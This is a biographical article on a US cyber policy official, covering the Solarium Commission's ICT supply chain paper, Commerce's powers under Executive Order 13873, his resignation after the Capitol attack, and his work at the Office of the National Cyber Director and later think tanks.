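On 19 October 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published *Building a Trusted ICT Supply Chain*, a white paper that expanded the industrial strategy. The staff page lists Costello as lead of Task Force Two and Robert Morgus, the commission's senior director for research and analysis, as lead writer. Costello therefore had a senior role in the area the paper covers, but the page does not describe what he contributed. He later gave 2020 as the year he moved to Commerce, so the listing may reflect work he had already finished.

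The paper identifies three dangers in relying on Chinese production. China could cut off supplies in a crisis, or a war could close the Pacific shipping routes. Someone with access to a factory could plant flaws in the equipment. Chinese firms could also steal the designs of American chips made in China and compete with the companies that developed them.

The evidence for dependence is strongest for materials and telecoms equipment. Between 2015 and 2018, China supplied 59 percent of American imports of germanium, which is used in fibre optics. It also led the world in rare earths, and the commissioners expected that lead to last for some time. In 2000 the American company Lucent was the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. By 2020 Cisco was the only large American manufacturer left, and it did not make everything a network needs, so American carriers bought mainly from Nokia and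 Ericsson.

The dependence in semiconductors was mostly on Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company had 54.1 percent of the world market for contract chip-making in early 2020. China was dependent too, since Chinese companies made only 14 percent of the chips used there in 2018. The commissioners thought China would probably miss its target of self-sufficiency by 2025, but pointed out that it had already captured the markets for telecoms equipment and solar panels.

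Under the five-part strategy, the government would identify the most important technologies, make sure enough of them could be produced in the United States or by its partners, protect supply chains from tampering, build up demand at home, and help trusted firms compete abroad. The paper's proposals included three to five manufacturing clusters, a national centre for supply chain intelligence, and three centres to test critical technology for flaws. Another proposal was for American development agencies to keep a list of contractors they could not use, including companies subject to China's national intelligence law.

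FCW's *Solarium Commission looks to boot China from the tech supply chain* (2020) led with the paper's line that "the United States has a China problem". Most of the paper's recommendations concern investment, research and coordination, so the plan was less of an expulsion than the headline suggests. The commissioners wrote that they were not simply choosing between coupling and decoupling. Costello's 2017 testimony on quantum technology also favored investment, but at Commerce he worked on restrictions.

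### Commerce and the power to block technology

Costello became deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security at the Department of Commerce in 2020. He was still at the commission when it published its March report, so he held the post for less than ten months. In a February 2021 announcement, a month after he left, CNAS credited him with establishing the department's intelligence analysis capability and leading its "analytical and regulatory efforts" on ICT supply chains. WestExec Advisors later used nearly the same words. Neither description includes how many analysts he had or what they produced.

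The two jobs belong together because Commerce, which is not a member of the US intelligence community, needs to know who controls a foreign supplier and what its government might ask of it to judge whether the supplier is dangerous. The commission had warned in March 2020 that stronger powers over supply chains would need more intelligence support.

Commerce's power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed on 15 May 2019. According to Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, the government could already review foreign investments in American companies, control exports of sensitive technology and examine foreign telecoms operators. Until the order, it had no general way to stop an adversary from sending risky technology into the country.

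The order applies to technology designed, made or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. "Transaction" covers buying, importing, installing and using a product. Commerce can review a single deal or restrict an entire class of technology.

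The order left the details to Commerce, which published an interim rule on 19 January 2021, twelve days after Costello resigned. The rule named China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as foreign adversaries. Under the rule, Commerce consults other departments, including Defense, State, Justice and Homeland Security, and tells the companies what it proposes to do. They have 30 days to object or suggest safeguards. Commerce then allows the transaction, with or without conditions, or prohibits it.

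Commerce first used the power in June 2024, against the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had reported in 2023 that former Russian intelligence officers at the company were still sharing client data with Russia's services. The federal government had removed Kaspersky's software from its own systems in 2017, and the 2024 decision effectively banned it for everyone else in the United States.

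The second use, in January 2025, covered a whole class of products. Commerce barred Chinese and Russian manufacturers from selling internet-connected cars in the United States and banned the sale of cars that use their software, both starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on hardware start with model year 2030. The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

By then the work had its own office, created in 2022 within the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2026 the Trump administration pushed out its director, Elizabeth Cannon, according to sources cited in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026). The department had recently dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones and had issued no rule for heavier trucks. A spokesperson for the bureau said the staffing changes would strengthen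 the office. Sherman, who had worked on a related data security programme at the Justice Department, considered the office "gutted" and warned that adversaries' technology would be harder to remove later. The legal power was still in force in February 2026, but Commerce had used it only twice in five years, so its use had always depended on officials' willingness to act.

### The resignation

Costello resigned on Thursday 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd of President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. The Hill's *Senior Commerce cybersecurity official resigns after Capitol riot* quotes his Twitter statement, which establishes the date because he wrote that he had resigned "today" and referred to the attack as "yesterday's events".

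Costello called the attack "an unprecedented attack on the core of our democracy" and wrote that a sitting president had incited it. He wrote that Trump had "long disregarded and diminished the rule of law and the constitution", and that this had now ended in "violent sedition" against Congress to overturn a valid election. He was sorry to leave his work on cybersecurity and national security unfinished, he wrote, but the attack left him "no choice".

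News organisations mostly reported Costello's resignation as one of many. The Hill gave it a separate article, which also listed other departures, including those of the deputy national security adviser, Matthew Pottinger, and the former White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney. The article said Costello "serves on" the Solarium Commission, but he had been on its staff and was never a commissioner. *Trump officials who have resigned in the wake of attack on Capitol* (Schumaker, 2021), an ABC News list that included two cabinet secretaries, gave him one sentence. Trump had 13 days left in office, and Mulvaney said his own resignation "doesn't affect the outcome".

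## The National Cyber Director's office and later work, from 2021

Costello spent about six months outside the executive branch after he resigned. In February 2021 he became an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. He also worked briefly as a senior adviser at WestExec Advisors and returned to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as deputy executive director. WestExec Advisors (2023) credits him with leading the commission's legislative efforts in that role, but does not name any bills. The order of these jobs is unclear. An article he published on 18 March describes him as a current member of the commission's staff, but the author's note beneath it lists only his former post there, his CNAS position and an adjunct professorship at the University of Maryland.

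### President Biden's supply chain order

In March 2021, Costello published *What the Biden Administration Gets Right and Wrong on ICT* with Robert Morgus, the lead writer of the commission's 2020 supply chain paper. The article assessed an executive order that President Biden had signed on 24 February. The order required federal departments to examine several supply chains, including those for communications technology, batteries, critical minerals and pharmaceuticals.

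Morgus and Costello thought the fact-finding was the strongest part. Officials had to identify goods for which the United States relied on unfriendly or unstable countries, and consider where the factories were and whether American manufacturers could modernise. They also welcomed the attempt to replace scattered departmental efforts with one strategy.

Their main criticism was that the order put nobody clearly in charge. It split responsibility for ICT between Homeland Security and Commerce. They wanted Commerce to lead, because it could restrict exports and, under Executive Order 13873, also keep risky foreign products out of the American market. The order also did not coordinate the existing programmes that reviewed foreign investment, federal purchases and equipment for the power grid. They suggested doing this by copying the Cyber Response Group, an Obama-era body in which agencies share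 information and coordinate their work on cybersecurity.

They also thought the administration could act before it finished its reviews, by setting up the supply chain intelligence centre that the commission had proposed and considering whether to give Commerce formal intelligence powers. It also needed to find money for manufacturing. A single semiconductor factory can cost up to $20 billion, and Morgus and Costello put the cost of reviving advanced manufacturing at more than $100 billion, possibly more than Congress would spend. They proposed a government-backed corporation to match private investors with strategic projects and offer loan guarantees.

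Much of this came from the commission's own paper, so they were judging Biden's order against a plan that Morgus had drafted. Costello was also recommending a bigger role for a department he had left ten weeks earlier. The case for a single lead agency doesn't depend on either fact, but they never consider what Homeland Security might do better.

### From Plan to Action

Costello argued for a stronger Commerce Department at much greater length in *From Plan to Action*, which CNAS published on 29 July 2021. His co-authors were Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst who directed CNAS's technology programme, and Megan Lamberth, a CNAS research associate. The report was the third in a series on how the United States should run a national technology strategy, and a US Air Force office paid for it.

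The authors thought a hands-off policy could no longer cope with China's trade practices. They defended industrial policy, meaning government action to develop particular parts of the economy, as long as it was narrow. One of their examples was SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip firms that the government began supporting in 1987 and that, they wrote, helped the industry recover by the mid-1990s. They also argued that national security had come to depend on civilian industry. The federal government paid for two-thirds of American research and development in the 1960s but less than a quarter by 2021, so officials knew too little about what companies were developing and who supplied them. Because no country can make every part of a modern chip alone, the authors preferred working with allies to pursuing self-sufficiency.

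They modeled their plan for Commerce on the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which combines policy, intelligence and enforcement against illicit finance. They reasoned that unsafe technology, like terrorist money, is a foreign threat that enters the country through ordinary commerce, so regulators can do more about it than the military can. They wanted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which dealt almost entirely with export controls, to also take on supply chain security. One new assistant secretary would run that work and another would run intelligence.

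They also asked Congress to make Commerce a member of the intelligence community. Commerce would then receive money from the intelligence budget and could clear some of its own staff to handle secrets. The law would keep the new intelligence office separate from bodies such as the Census Bureau, which depend on public trust.

The report cites the 2019 creation of Costello's old post as an example of the Commerce Department's "small steps". According to the report, the department still "lacks a fulsome intelligence analysis component". Five months earlier, CNAS had credited Costello with establishing such a capability, so whatever he set up was evidently limited.

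The authors were just as critical of Executive Order 13873, which Costello had worked on at Commerce. They objected that it rested on an emergency declaration a president could revoke, and that it was so broad that companies could not tell which purchases the department might block. They proposed a law under which Commerce would license foreign suppliers instead of reviewing individual deals. Companies under a foreign adversary's control would need a licence to sell products such as telecoms equipment, cloud services and widely used apps, and Commerce could attach security conditions. This would make things easier for American buyers, who could check a public list, but the authors don't estimate how many licences Commerce would have to process, and they acknowledge that the department is short of money and specialists.

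Another gap was the Berman Amendment, which exempts "informational materials" from the law on emergency economic powers. TikTok used it in 2020 to persuade a court to block President Trump's ban. The paper recommended that Congress narrow the exception so that it no longer covered the mass collection and sale of data. It also called for a national privacy law, because officials were regulating foreign firms' use of data case by case through investment reviews. In April 2024, Congress instead passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market.

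To improve coordination, the report proposed a Technology Security Coordination Group, again based on the Cyber Response Group. In 2020 ByteDance had faced an investment review and a separate ban on TikTok, but the law stopped the investment reviewers from sharing what they knew about a company with officials outside the review. A new deputy national security adviser and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) would chair the new group together. Costello had started work at ONCD that month, although the report's note about him doesn't mention it.

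The paper criticises the division of responsibility for technology among too many bodies, yet it proposes five new offices, centres or groups without giving their costs. Commerce later followed one of its recommendations by putting the department's supply chain office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, though under a director instead of an assistant secretary.

### The law behind ONCD

The idea of a powerful White House cyber official was more than a decade old. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman and Solarium commissioner, first encountered it while co-chairing a CSIS commission on cybersecurity for the 44th presidency. Langevin (2020) says in *National Cyber Director Act* that he then spent nine years trying to pass a bill. Presidents Bush and Obama improved coordination within the White House, but neither gave the responsible official enough authority. John Bolton, President Trump's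 national security adviser, then abolished the coordinator's post, which Langevin said finally persuaded Congress to act.

The Solarium Commission recommended a National Cyber Director in March 2020. Its commissioners argued in testimony that four administrations had struggled over 20 years to coordinate cyber policy. Senator King wanted a single accountable official in the executive branch, "one throat to choke". Langevin's bill to create the post became section 1752 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021.

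The U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity. The director coordinates how agencies carry out national strategy, reviews their budget proposals and prepares the government's response to major attacks. The director cannot direct a military operation, an intelligence operation or a criminal investigation, and department heads keep all their existing powers.

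DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the director has almost no legal authority beyond hiring staff. The director can tell an agency that its cyber budget is too small, but can't make the agency change it. The president must approve the response plans, and can ignore the director and ask someone else for advice. Because the Senate confirms the director, the president can delegate legal powers to the director, but not to most White House aides. DeBacker suggested that the president could use this to give the director a formal role in Commerce's supply chain reviews.

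A Lawfare guide to the new position, apparently by Costello and Mark Montgomery, the Solarium Commission's executive director, describes a similarly modest job. The director was to "connect, complement, and strengthen" existing organisations without duplicating them.

### Chief of staff, July 2021 to 2022

The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, another Solarium commissioner, as the first director on 17 June 2021. Costello became his chief of staff in July, according to MeriTalk, which took the news from his LinkedIn page. Inglis joked in August that the office had "doubled in size" when Costello arrived.

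The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) at first had no appropriation of its own. MeriTalk's *Inglis Sees NCD Office Growing to Around 75 People* reported that the White House had made about $250,000 available, enough for three or four hires. In *Testimony of the National Cyber Director* (Inglis, 2021), Inglis told senators in September that he ran a "young and still small office". FedScoop reported that he had candidates ready but could not hire them until Congress provided money. The infrastructure act of November 2021 gave ONCD $21 million to last through September 2022. By August 2022 the office had about 55 employees, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

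Inglis estimated in 2021 that ONCD needed 75 people. The statute also sets a limit of 75, but only on employees the director may hire outside the usual civil service rules. The director can hire others under those rules and, since December 2021, borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years, so the office's total staff can exceed 75.

In October 2021 Inglis published a statement of the office's purpose, which was to promote common standards across federal agencies, work more closely with companies, check that cyber budgets matched policy, and prepare the country's workforce and technology for future threats. The statement was in Inglis's name, and Costello's contribution to it is unknown.

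WestExec, CSIS and Carnegie Mellon all call Costello the "principal architect" of ONCD, in nearly identical biographies. The description is plausible if it refers to setting up the office after July 2021, because he arrived when ONCD had almost no staff, and a chief of staff would normally have a large part in hiring and organisation. However, Coker (2025), in *Remarks National Cyber Director Coker at Foundation for the Defense of Democracies*, credited Inglis with starting ONCD as an "Army of one".

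The evidence doesn't support the phrase as a description of who designed the office in law. In December 2020, Langevin thanked more than a dozen congressional aides by name and gave particular credit to his legislative director, Nick Leiserson. He praised the Solarium staff as a group but named only Montgomery. He did not name Costello, who was then at Commerce. Leiserson later became ONCD's deputy chief of staff, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Appointments Made Since Its Establishment* (2022).

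### The National Cybersecurity Strategy

Costello had left the chief of staff's post by November 2022, when Michael Hochman took over, according to BC Law Magazine's *A Cyber Role Like No Other* (2023). WestExec announced Costello's return to the firm on 28 February 2023. Two days later the White House published the National Cybersecurity Strategy, whose drafting ONCD had led. The strategy called for software makers, cloud providers and other large companies to take over some of the responsibility for security that fell on individuals, schools and small businesses. It also aimed to make long-term investment in security more attractive than quick fixes.

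ONCD told GAO in August 2022 that work on the strategy was well under way. Costello was therefore probably chief of staff for part of the drafting and may have helped to organise it, but nothing connects him with its contents. At the launch, recorded in CSIS's *The Biden-Harris Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy*, the acting director, Kemba Walden, thanked Inglis and named Rob Knake and Harry Krejsa among the staff who had led the process. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, named Knake and Steve Kelly, of her own staff. Neither named Costello in those thanks. Knake was the obvious person to credit, because the White House had announced him in May 2022 as the deputy director responsible for strategy and budget.

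### WestExec, CSIS and Carnegie Mellon

Costello returned to WestExec as a principal. The firm advises businesses on geopolitical risk, and his work there includes export controls, investment screening and trade with China, so he advises companies on some of the kinds of regulation he had helped to run or proposed to strengthen. The firm did not name any of his clients in its announcement.

On 6 June 2023 CSIS appointed him deputy director and senior fellow of its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which had opened that spring. CSIS (2023) said he would help the center's director, Gregory C. Allen, coordinate its research and events. He has made few published statements on AI, and *From Plan to Action* mentions it mainly alongside 5G and quantum science, as one of several technologies that would affect jobs, prosperity and security.

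He has since moved to a less central role at CSIS, which lists him as a non-resident senior associate in its Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program. Carnegie Mellon lists him as a non-resident fellow at its Institute for Strategy & Technology, and WestExec still lists him as a principal. A speaker biography from IDGA, a conference organiser, also calls him a senior adviser to Solarium 2.0, which continues the commission's work outside government. These pages are undated, and at least WestExec's is out of date, because it still mentions his CNAS fellowship while CNAS calls him a former fellow. His main publications since leaving ONCD are the *China Brief* articles on the PLA, which are not about export controls or his time in the White House.

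### ONCD in late 2026

On 19 November, Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive who had led ONCD since August 2025, was leaving. He had overseen President Trump's cybersecurity strategy and helped the administration rethink its AI security policy after powerful new models appeared. He lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security, and his departure made the administration's cyber policy less certain. ONCD still exists by law, but by DeBacker's reading the president does not have to nominate a successor, and any new director's influence would depend largely on the president's support.
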